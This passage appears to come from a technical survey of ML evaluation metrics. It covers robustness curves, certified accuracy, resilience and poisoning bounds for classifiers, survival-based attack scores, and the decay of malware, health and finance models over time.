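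The distances also determine accuracy at every attack strength. If the attacker may make changes up to size $\epsilon$, the model stays correct on exactly the cases with $\rho(x) > \epsilon$. Plotting accuracy under attack against $\epsilon$ gives a strength curve, which starts at ordinary accuracy and never rises as $\epsilon$ grows. For example, if five cases have distances of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, accuracy starts at 0.8 and drops to 0.6 at $\epsilon = 1$, 0.4 at $\epsilon = 2$, 0.2 at $\epsilon = 4$ and 0 at $\epsilon = 8$. The area under this curve is $0.8 + 0.6 + 2(0.4) + 4(0.2) = 3.0$, which is also the average distance.

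*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, an early paper to use such curves, compared 15 attacks and 16 defences on images. It plotted accuracy and attack success rate against both the permitted size of the change to an image and the strength of the attack.

A single accuracy under attack is one point on the curve, and curves can cross. Suppose the figures given for A, B and C come from attacks of strength 2 on some scale, and the tester then adds other strengths:

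| Strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Model A performs best against weak attacks, model C at attack strength 2, and model B against anything stronger. A buyer who faces stronger attacks but tests only at strength 2 would wrongly choose C over B.

### Expected viable performance

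The area under the whole curve takes every strength into account, but it also rewards a model for being right 20% of the time instead of 10%, when neither is of any use. McCoppin and colleagues therefore give credit only above a usable floor $\tau$. If $a(\epsilon)$ is accuracy at strength $\epsilon$, and $D_\tau$ is the first strength at which it drops below the floor, expected viable performance is

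$$\text{EVP}(\tau) = \int_0^{D_\tau} a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon.$$

In practice, the tester measures accuracy at several attack strengths, replaces any value below the floor with 0, and adds up the areas under the curve between neighbouring points. For detector C with a floor of 0.75, this gives $(0.92+0.87)/2 + (0.87+0.80)/2 + (0.80+0)/2 = 2.13$.

| Floor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
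| 0.75 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 2.13 |
| 0.50 | 1.39 | 2.57 | 2.13 |

A different detector is best at each floor. McCoppin and colleagues found something similar for real ResNet50 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. When the floor was above about 95% accuracy, an ordinarily trained model did best. Between 85% and 95%, a model trained to withstand small changes did best, and as the floor dropped further, the best models were those trained against larger and larger changes. Training against large changes lowers accuracy on unaltered and slightly altered images, and when the floor is high, that loss determines which model is best.

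The steps between attack strengths have to be small, because coarse steps can change which model ranks higher. In the invented example, A beats B at a floor of 0.75 with coarse steps, but B leads by 1.42 to 1.18 if accuracy falls in a straight line between the measured strengths. McCoppin and colleagues recommend steps of at most 0.1 on their $\ell_2$ scale, which requires many more attacked images than a single accuracy figure does.

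Two older measures also use the curve. ARA is the area between a model's curve and the accuracy of random guessing, so it has no floor tied to the application. ROBY has a floor, but it measures only the share of plausible attack strengths at which the model's accuracy stays above it. Comparing models therefore requires using the same maximum attack strength for all of them, and 99% accuracy counts the same as accuracy just above the floor.

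The floor should come from the application. McCoppin and colleagues give the example of a mail sorter that reads handwriting and stops saving money once its error rate exceeds 5%. For users with no such figure, they suggest a default accuracy based on the number of classes: 75% for two, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. The 1.7% default is well above chance, but a classifier that is wrong 98% of the time seems unlikely to be useful.

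Expected viable performance also weights all attack strengths equally. This is reasonable if the tester does not know how strong the attacker is, but an attacker who can make a change of size 3 has no reason to stop at 1. If the attacker's limit is known, accuracy at that limit is the better measure.

### Measured and certified values

The definition of accuracy under attack covers every permitted change, but an actual attack tries only some of them. If an attack fails on a case, a better one may still succeed, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Adding a stronger attack to the test can only lower the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged.

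*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the results of two attacks on the same models and the same 1,000 ImageNet images. For eleven of the models, the stronger attack lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 6.0 points more than the weaker one. It also reversed the order of two models, which scored 48.4% and 46.0% under the weaker attack but 42.4% and 43.1% under the stronger one. The first model's apparent lead disappeared, though the final gap of seven images is too small to show which model is better.

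Testers who tailor their attacks to a particular defence have repeatedly found that published defences are much weaker than the original evaluations suggested.

A certificate bounds the value from the other side. It proves that no permitted change to a given case can alter the model's answer, so the share of cases that are both correct and certified is a lower bound:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true accuracy under attack} \le \text{measured accuracy under attack}.$$

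Suppose someone certifies detector C on 0.72 of the test cases. B's true value can't be higher than its measured 0.70, so C is better at this attack strength whatever attacks appear later. If the certificates covered only 0.60 of the cases, a new attack could still lower C's value below B's.

Certificates require a lot of computation, and McCoppin and colleagues note that exact guarantees can be intractable and that some methods give only probabilistic ones. A certificate also covers only the stated threat model. Scores that estimate robustness from a model's internal properties give neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. One such score, CLEVER, uses how steeply the model's output changes near a given input, and a later study found successful attacks on models to which CLEVER had given good scores.

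### Image benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*RobustBench* (2020) is the standard leaderboard for image classifiers. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks, and adds results from outside testers who tailor their attacks to a model. It also accepts models with certified robustness and invites researchers to contribute better attacks.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 models from its four tracks. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of 10. A limit of 8/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

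| Track | Models | Mean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The best model on the first track has an accuracy of 93.6% without an attack and 75.28% under attack. The attack success rate is therefore 25% over all images and 20% over those the model classifies correctly without an attack. The model dates from 2024, and neither CIFAR-10 track in Bunzel's analysis contains a newer one, possibly because researchers have stopped submitting models rather than stopped improving them.

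Bunzel's main point is that robustness papers rarely show how much accuracy hardening loses, because they report the hardened model's accuracy but seldom an ordinary model's. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%, 5.9 points above the leader of the first track. The ten most robust ImageNet models are on average 13.1 points below the best ordinary model. Part of the difference comes from better designs among the ordinary models. When all models in each track are compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average gap is 7.6 points on the first CIFAR-10 track and 8.5 on ImageNet.

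These results do not carry over directly to malware. A change of 8/255 barely alters what a picture shows, but changing a single byte can break a program, while adding thousands may leave it working. The permitted set in a malware test must therefore contain only changes that keep the file working.

### Calzavara's resilience

Accuracy under attack still depends on which cases happened to be in the test set. The sense of resilience that Calzavara and colleagues propose is meant to reduce this dependence. Its formal definition builds on two simpler properties:

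- A classifier is stable on a case $x$ if $g(z)=g(x)$ for every $z$ in $A(x)$, so no permitted attack changes its answer.
- It is robust on $x$ if it is stable there and its answer is right.
- It is resilient on $x$ if it is robust on $x$ and stable on every case in $N(x)$, the set of neighbours that could have turned up in place of $x$.

A classifier's exact accuracy under attack is the share of test cases on which it is robust. Resilience requires only that its predictions be stable on neighbouring inputs, because those inputs have no labels to check the predictions against.

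Calzavara and colleagues explain the method on a small decision tree with two features. If the first feature is at most 10, the tree answers +1 when the second is at most 5 and −1 otherwise. If the first feature is above 10, it answers +1 when the second is at most 8 and −1 otherwise. The attacker may change one feature by up to 1. Suppose that neighbours lie within 0.5 in each feature, and take three cases that the tree gets right:

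| Case | Answer | Robust? | Resilient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 6) | −1 | No: lowering the second feature to 5 gives +1 | No |
| (12, 6.8) | +1 | Yes: the second feature can reach only 7.8 | No: the neighbour (12, 7.3) can reach 8.3 |
| (13, 6) | +1 | Yes | Yes: no neighbour can get past 7.5 |

Accuracy is 1, robustness is 2/3 and resilience is 1/3. If the sample had contained (12, 7.2) instead of (12, 6.8), robustness would have dropped to 1/3, while accuracy and resilience would have stayed the same.

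Calzavara and colleagues use the tree alone to find where it could be unstable, because a tester cannot check infinitely many neighbours one at a time. Their analysis follows every branch and records which cases reach each leaf unaltered, which ones an attacker could push there, and how much of the attacker's budget that would use. The tree may be unstable wherever a case can reach one leaf unaltered and a leaf with a different answer after an attack.

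In the example, the unstable area has three parts. The first two cover values of the second feature from 4 to 6 where the first feature is below 10, and from 7 to 9 where it is above 10. The third is a strip where the first feature is between 9 and 11, the second is between 5 and 8, and the two halves of the tree give different predictions. The tree's thresholds determine the unstable area, so no test data is needed to find it. A test case counts as resilient if the tree is robust on it and its whole neighbourhood lies outside the unstable area.

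For ensembles, which combine the votes of several trees, the number of regions grows exponentially. The analysis splits doubtful regions into smaller ones until it reaches a limit, then treats any that remain undecided as unstable. The result is a lower bound on resilience, just as a certificate gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack.

The experiments used three small public datasets, on diabetes, breast cancer and RNA sequences. Calzavara and colleagues first made 100 variants of each test set by replacing every case with a random neighbour, keeping only variants on which accuracy was roughly the same. For an ordinary seven-tree ensemble on the breast cancer data, using neighbours within a distance of 0.07, accuracy ranged from 0.941 to 0.956, but robustness from 0.904 to 0.956.

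They then compared ordinary trees with trees hardened against attack during training. The results for single trees of depth 5 show how the measures can disagree:

| Data | Tree | Accuracy | Robustness | Resilience (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA | Ordinary | 0.874 | 0.433 | 0.330 |
| RNA | Hardened | 0.810 | 0.703 | 0.641 |
| Breast cancer | Ordinary | 0.956 | 0.911 | 0.874 |
| Breast cancer | Hardened | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.793 |

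On the RNA data, the ordinary tree is more accurate, but the hardened tree scores higher on both robustness and resilience, so robustness alone would have been enough to change the choice. On the breast cancer data, the hardened tree leads by four cases on robustness but trails by eleven on resilience, based on the test set of about 135 cases that the scores imply. This reversal may occur because training against an attack of a fixed size leaves many cases only just out of the attacker's reach.

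Calzavara and colleagues combined the worst neighbours from their 100 variants into a single test set. The hardened tree's exact robustness on that set was 0.793, which matches the low value from their analysis and shows that the analysis was not overcautious.

How much resilience adds to accuracy under attack depends on the threat model. Suppose the attacker may change every feature by up to $\delta$, and neighbours lie within $\varepsilon$ in every feature. A case is then resilient exactly when the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within $\delta+\varepsilon$ of it. Resilience therefore equals accuracy under attack at strength $\delta+\varepsilon$, a point further along the strength curve. In the experiments above, the two measures were distinct because the attacker could change only one feature while neighbours could differ in all of them.

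The tester also has to choose $\varepsilon$, and a larger value always gives lower resilience. The method analyses a single tree in less than a second, but an ensemble of 17 trees took about 16 minutes on 20 parallel threads. It covers only decision trees and ensembles that decide by majority vote.

### Corrupted training data

All the measures above assume that the attacker acts after training. Park, Weimer and Lee (2017), in *Resilient Linear Classification*, consider an attacker who alters the training data instead. They also use the word "resilience", but what they measure is a worst-case error, so lower is better. Let $D$ be the clean training data and $D'$ a version in which the attacker has altered at most $\alpha^+$ positive and $\alpha^-$ negative examples. The classifier learns from $D'$ and the tester scores it on $D$:

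$$V(\alpha^+,\alpha^-) = \max_{D,\,D'}\ \max(\text{false negative rate},\ \text{false positive rate}).$$

The outer maximum covers every possible clean dataset of the given size and every permitted alteration, so $V$ describes a learning method rather than one trained model. The inner maximum takes the larger of the two error rates, so a low error rate on one class does not offset a high one on the other. A value of 1 means the attacker can make the classifier wrong on every positive or every negative example.

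Park and colleagues prove that a single altered example can produce that worst value in a family of common linear methods, including support vector machines (SVMs) and logistic regression. These methods penalize an error more the further it lies from the boundary, so one extreme example can outweigh all the others. A method that only counts errors avoids this weakness, and it becomes more robust if the classifier must also be right on more than half of each class in the altered data. With this majority rule, $V$ stays below 1 until the attacker controls half of one class. Park and colleagues show that none of the linear methods they consider can do better.

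They tested the three methods on heart-rhythm records, with 37 positive and 49 negative examples:

| Altered examples | SVM | Error counting | Error counting with majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 negative | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 16 positive and 21 negative | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.59 |

Accuracy on a clean test set doesn't show these differences, because all three methods perform perfectly on unaltered data. The error rate of 0.59 is the highest the tests found, so it is only a lower bound on the worst case. By Park and colleagues' formula, the worst case here can be as high as 0.92. The guarantee is weak even at lower levels of corruption. With 10 of the 50 examples in each class altered, the classifier may still be wrong on 60% of a class.

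The theory covers linear classifiers with two classes and assumes that some linear boundary separates the clean data perfectly, which is rarely true of real data. All the scores are on training data, so they do not include the ordinary loss on new cases. Counting errors directly is also slow, so Park and colleagues used only a fifth of the heart data.

### Time to failure and the TRASH score

None of these measures includes the attacker's effort. Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, measure it in computing time. They borrow survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live and engineers use to study how long parts last. Let $T$ be the time until an attack produces a wrong answer. The survival function is the chance that the classifier is still right at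 time $t$, and the area under it is the expected survival time:

$$S(t) = P(T \ge t), \qquad E[T] = \int_0^{t^*} S(t)\,dt$$

where $t^*$ is the longest time observed. The model then relates survival to properties such as the number of layers, the size of the permitted change or the type of defence. In an accelerated failure time model, each property stretches or shrinks the time axis:

$$S_\theta(t) = S_0\!\left(\frac{t}{\phi}\right), \qquad \phi = \exp(\theta_1x_1+\dots+\theta_px_p).$$

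$S_0$ is a baseline curve, the $x$ values are the properties and the $\theta$ values are their fitted effects. If a property's fitted effect is 0.7, adding one unit of it roughly doubles survival time, since $e^{0.7}\approx 2$. Developers can therefore estimate how much each design choice changes survival time, which they can't do from a list of accuracies.

The TRASH score compares the result with the cost of training:

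$$\text{TRASH} = \frac{\text{training time per sample}}{\text{expected survival time}}.$$

Suppose training on 50,000 images takes 5,000 seconds, or 0.1 seconds per image. If the classifier survives an attack for 0.02 seconds on average, its score is 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. If it survives for 2 seconds, its score is 0.05. Meyers and colleagues consider a model broken when its score is above 1, because attacking it takes less time per image than training it.

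They ran tens of thousands of experiments with ResNet image classifiers of up to 152 layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their preferred survival model fitted well, with a concordance of 0.92 on held-out data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering of survival times. Deeper networks survived slightly longer, mainly because they took longer to answer each attack query. Training time grew much faster than survival time, so the smallest network tended to have the best score. Every configuration did very badly against two of the simplest attacks.

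Meyers and colleagues conclude that ResNet is "hopelessly insecure", a broader claim than their experiments support. They tested defences that alter a model's inputs or outputs, but left out adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, because it takes too long. Most of the strong models on image leaderboards use adversarial training, and many are closely related to ResNet.

A developer can improve the score by making the model slower to answer or faster to train, though neither change makes its answers harder to alter. The score also assumes that the attacker and developer use similar hardware. A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe, because it compares one training example with one attack, while a real developer has to complete the whole training run and an attacker may need only one success. In the example with a score of 0.05, training took 5,000 seconds and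 the average attack took 2 seconds.

The doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) argues that accuracy is an impractical metric for safety-critical systems because meeting even the weakest standards would require millions of test samples after every change to a model. Survival models need far fewer samples because attacks make failures common, but for the same reason they provide little information about rare failures in ordinary use, which the standards also cover.

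## Performance over time

A company may keep the same detector for years, so its performance on later files matters too. Over four periods of later files, detector A's F1 falls from 0.95 to 0.50, B's only from 0.88 to 0.82, and C's from 0.86 to 0.38, although C did best under attack. B came second both on the held-out files and under attack, but it is the clear choice for a buyer who expects to go years without retraining.

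### Decay curves

A decay curve plots a model's score against the time since training. The tester trains the model on data up to a cut-off date, divides the later data into equal periods, and scores the model on each period without retraining it. Kan and colleagues, for example, scored Drebin and DeepDrebin on each of the 48 months in their four-year test. Their rules for a fair split apply within every period. Shorter periods show sudden changes more clearly, but each period needs enough malware for a meaningful score.

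The alternative is a cumulative curve, where each point covers all the test data so far. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious files in each of the first three months and 10 of 100 in the fourth. Its recall for the fourth month is 0.10, but its cumulative recall is 280/400, or 0.70. A cumulative curve would understate a later recovery in the same way. Kan and colleagues accept cumulative scores to show a smoothed trend, but always prefer separate scores to show real performance.

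### Area Under Time

Two decay curves are hard to compare by eye when they cross, so the TESSERACT studies reduce each curve to one number, the Area Under Time (AUT). If $m_k$ is the score in period $k$ and there are $N$ periods,

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{m_k+m_{k+1}}{2}.$$

Each term is the average of the scores in two neighbouring periods, and dividing by $N-1$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. For detector A, the three terms are 0.875, 0.725 and 0.575, so its AUT is 0.725. B's AUT is 0.85 and C's is 0.62.

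DeepDrebin's short-lived lead over Drebin in Kan and colleagues' test was a lead in the AUT of F1: 0.64 against 0.61 over the first 24 months, but 0.49 against 0.50 over all 48. A gap of 0.01 is no reason to prefer either detector. (The F1 of 0.47 that Kan and colleagues report for Drebin over the same four years is probably lower because it pools all the apps, while AUT gives every month equal weight.)

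AUT also has the weaknesses of the score used to compute it. When Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware in Drebin's training data from about 10% to 55%, its AUT over 48 months hardly changed, from 0.50 to 0.51. But false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053, which would mean much more work for analysts who had to check every alarm, while missed malicious apps fell from 13,251 to 10,409.

Researchers have adopted testing on later data more readily than the AUT metric. McFadden, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of "TESSERACT"*, list 61 papers that cited the original study and removed temporal bias from their evaluations, but only 10 that used AUT. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Windows malware detectors, includes a measure similar to AUT, which combines the F1 scores from successive periods into a score from 0 to 1.

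### AUT and the plain average

A detector whose F1 over four periods is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 has an AUT of 0.75. A second detector with the same values in reverse order and a third that scores 0.75 throughout have the same AUT, even though the first needs replacing and the second is improving.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2026), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, leave AUT out of their evaluation because it "essentially duplicates average metrics". The algebra supports them. If $\bar m$ is the plain average of the period scores, then

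$$\text{AUT}-\bar m = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\bar m-\frac{m_1+m_N}{2}\right).$$

With 48 months, the two differ by at most about 0.02. They are identical for A, B and C because each detector's scores fall in a straight line.

AUT can differ more from a plain average when there are only a few periods, because the formula gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others. This is a drawback because the model is oldest and most likely to fail in the last period. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a malware competition that ranks detectors by AUT over four test rounds, with apps from 2020 to 2022. A detector that scored 0.80 in the first three rounds and 0.40 in the last would have an AUT of 0.73. It would beat one that scored 0.72 in every round, although the first detector's plain average is only 0.70.

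Kan and colleagues had already acknowledged that one AUT for a whole test can hide what happens in particular periods. Their remedy is to calculate it over shorter observation windows:

| Months after training | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 13–24 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 25–36 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 37–48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

DeepDrebin's lead over 24 months comes entirely from the second year. Measured in three-month windows, Drebin's AUT fell from 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 0.14 in the fourth, a drop that the four-year figure of 0.50 does not show. Shorter windows reveal detail that a single AUT figure hides, but AUT is still close to an average within each window, and a plain average over the same months would show these changes equally well.

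### Slope, time to a floor, volatility and trend

Other measures can separate curves that have the same AUT:

- The slope is the change in score per period along the best-fitting straight line.
- The time to a floor is the first period in which the score is below the minimum the operator can accept.
- Volatility is the standard deviation of the period scores.
- The Mann-Kendall statistic compares every pair of periods. It takes the number of pairs in which the later score is higher, subtracts the number in which it is lower, and divides by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the score always rises and −1 if it always falls.

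The table uses a floor of 0.70 and adds a detector whose F1 swings up and down.

| F1 over four periods | AUT | Slope | First period below 0.70 | Standard deviation | Mann-Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.725 | −0.15 | Third | 0.17 | −1 |
| B | 0.85 | −0.02 | None | 0.02 | −1 |
| C | 0.62 | −0.16 | Third | 0.18 | −1 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.10 | Fourth | 0.11 | −1 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.10 | First | 0.11 | 1 |
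| 0.75 throughout | 0.75 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.75 | 0 | Second | 0.11 | 0 |

The slope doesn't measure how good the model is, so a detector that is equally useless every year has a perfect slope of 0. Fitting a line also assumes that performance changes at a constant rate. A line through Drebin's four yearly AUTs falls by 0.11 a year and would give an AUT below 0.25 in the fifth year, although the AUTs for the third and fourth years were the same.

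Time to a floor is the easiest of these measures to act on, because it gives a date by which to retrain. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) uses it for a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The model's F1 score fell below target after the test window moved forward two months. But the measure stops at the first crossing, so a brief dip counts the same as a permanent collapse, and the improving detector in the table counts as failing in its first period. The result also depends on the floor. With a floor of 0.75 instead of 0.70, C would fail one period before A.

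Volatility ignores the order of the scores, so it can't distinguish the falling detector from the rising or swinging one. It still matters to anyone who has to plan around a model. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which studied 1.35 million loans in annual windows, argues that instability can matter as much as a decline in the average.

The Mann-Kendall statistic does not measure the size of a change. B loses 0.06 and A loses 0.45, but both get −1. It also does not detect cycles, and a value near 0 could mean that a model is steady or fluctuating widely. Herzog and colleagues therefore read it together with the standard deviation.

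Their results for DeepDrebin show why. They mainly test whether detectors' confidence is reliable, but they also report these measures on three collections of Android apps. The figures below are for a version of DeepDrebin that they retrained every month with labels for 50 new apps, so the figures don't show how the detector would decay without retraining.

| Collection | Average F1 | Standard deviation | Mann-Kendall |
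|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph (2012–2018) | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Transcendent (2014–2018) | 0.83 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| AndroZoo (2019–2021) | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The detector's F1 on AndroZoo averages 0.54 and varies enormously from month to month, yet judged by trend alone, it does better there than on Transcendent. More labels don't always improve stability. On APIGraph, the standard deviation for another detector, HCC, rose from 0.03–0.04 to 0.15 when monthly labels increased to 400.

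### How the choice of data shapes the curve

All of these measures start from a given decay curve. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, show how much the curve depends on the way researchers assemble their data. They compared APIGraph with Transcendent, which has the same size and covers the same years as Kan and colleagues' dataset. Both datasets follow the rules for a fair split, but all five detectors in the study had consistently higher F1 scores on APIGraph over the same years.

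One reason a result can mislead is what Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. They trained each detector on one year of Transcendent and calculated its AUT on the next:

| Detector | 2014, tested on 2015 | 2015, tested on 2016 | 2016, tested on 2017 | 2017, tested on 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
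| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

A researcher who used only the last split would conclude that MalScan was the best of the three. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits, which they call A-AUT. This improves on a single AUT, but four splits are still few. Drebin's lead of 0.02 over DeepDrebin is much smaller than the variation between years.

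The same table helps show whether a model's scores fall because the model is getting old or because newer files are harder for any model, which a decay curve from a single training date can't show. When Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on 2014 data, it had an AUT of 0.39 in both 2017 and 2018. With training data from the previous year, it reached 0.63 on 2017 and 0.80 on 2018. The model's age therefore explains almost all of the low 2018 score, but 2017 was a difficult year even for a recently trained model.

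The dates on the horizontal axis may be wrong too. Transcendent orders apps by the date stored in the program file, which attackers can easily change and newer development tools remove by default. Old malware also reappears. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the apps available in 2025, the 2017 and 2018 portions contained more malware from families already present in 2014 than when they used only apps available in 2019. A later sample would therefore probably make decay look gentler. They recommend using the date an app entered its market. The date of first submission to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, is a poor substitute because, for malware from 2023, it matched Google Play's upload date no better than a random date did.

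The way apps are labeled can also affect measured performance. APIGraph counts an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flag it, which favors malware that is easy to detect. When Chow and colleagues resampled it with lower thresholds, HCC's AUT over the last 18 months of the test fell from 0.84 with the original data to 0.79 with a threshold of four engines and 0.68 with a threshold of two. On Transcendent, changing the threshold made no statistically clear difference. *ThreatIntel-Andro* (2025) found that combined labels from several automated tools disagreed with experts in 34.1% of cases, and warns that such errors distort timelines of how malware evolves.

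A change in where the apps come from can look like decay. When Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on Google Play apps, it had an F1 of 0.78 on Google Play apps but 0.27 on apps from other markets. The passage of time played no part in this experiment. If a dataset draws more heavily on other markets in its later years, F1 will fall for that reason alone.

Months with few apps cause a smaller problem. The Transcendent dataset has only 75 apps from December 2016, and leaving that month out raised HCC's AUT from 0.46 to 0.49. This 0.03 increase is larger than the gap between Drebin and DeepDrebin over 48 months.

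Few published datasets avoid these problems. Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 Android malware datasets and found that 40 violated at least three of their five recommendations. Researchers had evaluated only seven of the 42 on more than one split by date. Chow and colleagues also followed their recommendations to build a dataset of Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, of which 10% are malware. The average AUT of the five detectors on it ranged from 0.27 to 0.46.

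### Late and missing labels

Historical data already includes the correct labels, but after deployment they may take months to arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model, because customers need time to dispute charges. With a 120-day wait, a decay curve drawn at the end of December would stop at the end of August, and a drop below the model's performance floor in September would go unnoticed until January.

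*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that when labels arrive late, the measured score merely lags, provided that neither the delay nor the choice of which cases get labels depends on the model's decision or the true answer. If either does, the score is biased, and waiting longer won't correct it.

Suppose analysts check only the files a detector flags. The detector catches 80 of 100 malicious files in the first year and 50 of 100 in the second, with 40 false alarms each year. The analysts never see the malware it missed, so measured recall is 1.0 in both years. Measured F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.71, while true F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.53. The measured score is too high in both years and shows less than half of the decline. Slope, volatility and time to a floor would all be wrong if calculated from these measured scores. To avoid this,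 the analysts could also check a random sample of the files the detector did not flag.

Some monitoring tools estimate accuracy or F1 without labels, using the model's own confidence. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, these estimates become less reliable under the conditions in which operators most need them.

### Decay outside malware

The broadest early study of decay in other fields is *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). It used 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and four standard types of model, including ridge regression and a neural network. Vela and colleagues simulated 20,000 deployments for each of the 128 combinations of dataset and model. In each deployment, they trained a model on a year of data ending on a random date and tested it a random number of days later.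 They divided its mean squared error on that test by its error at the time of training.

Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Sometimes the error grew gradually, and sometimes it rose sharply after a year of good results. In other cases, the typical error stayed low while the spread of errors widened, or the error rose and fell with the seasons. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after a year while ridge regression stayed accurate. They conclude that drift in the data can trigger degradation but can't fully explain it, because the choice of model matters so much.

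Vela and colleagues also express time to a floor as a probability, the share of simulated deployments at each age whose error is still less than double its starting value. This is more informative than a single crossing date because it covers many possible starting dates. The 91% is harder to interpret because they do not say how large an increase in error counted as degradation. For share prices, part of the increase may come from higher prices, since the same percentage error produces four times the squared error when a price doubles.

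In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. They recalculated its scores for more than 5 million veterans a year and treated the riskiest 10% as flagged. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, precision fell from 18.3% to 14.3% and F1 from 26.6% to 22.0%, while accuracy and AUC were stable.

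Most of this decline seems to have come from a drop in the outcome rate, from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. When the model always flags a tenth of patients, precision equals recall times the outcome rate, divided by 0.10. Recall was about 0.48 at both ends of the period, which gives $0.48 \times 0.038/0.10 = 0.18$ for 2016 and $0.48 \times 0.030/0.10 = 0.14$ for 2020, matching the measured values. The model was about as good at finding high-risk patients as before, but there were fewer of them. A clinic with limited staff would still have to deal with the extra false alarms, but retraining would do little to prevent them.

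Kolla and colleagues associate the decline with the COVID-19 pandemic, but more than half of it had already appeared in the scores from December 2019, for which F1 was 23.9%. The 90 days after those scores came mostly before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals.

The same problem appears in other studies. In *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials*, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.881 for the first month of the test, when 45% of claims were denied, and 0.777 for the full year, when 33% were. AUC, which does not depend on the share of denied claims, was only 0.035 lower for the full year. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud model's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods, and the steepest drop coincided with a fall in the fraud rate. Retrained versions did better but also declined. Anyone who plots F1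 or precision over time should therefore plot the share of positives beside it.

AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, often decays slowly in medicine and finance. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong hospital data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data.

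A model's predicted probabilities can become less accurate even when it ranks cases as well as before. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), AUC, which measures ranking, was no lower on later loans than on the original data, but the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, worsened by almost 0.05. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. The model was trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and not updated afterward. Its average AUC from 2018 to 2023 was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in training, but over the same period its average daily error in predicting the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

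## Whether a model's confidence stays reliable as data change

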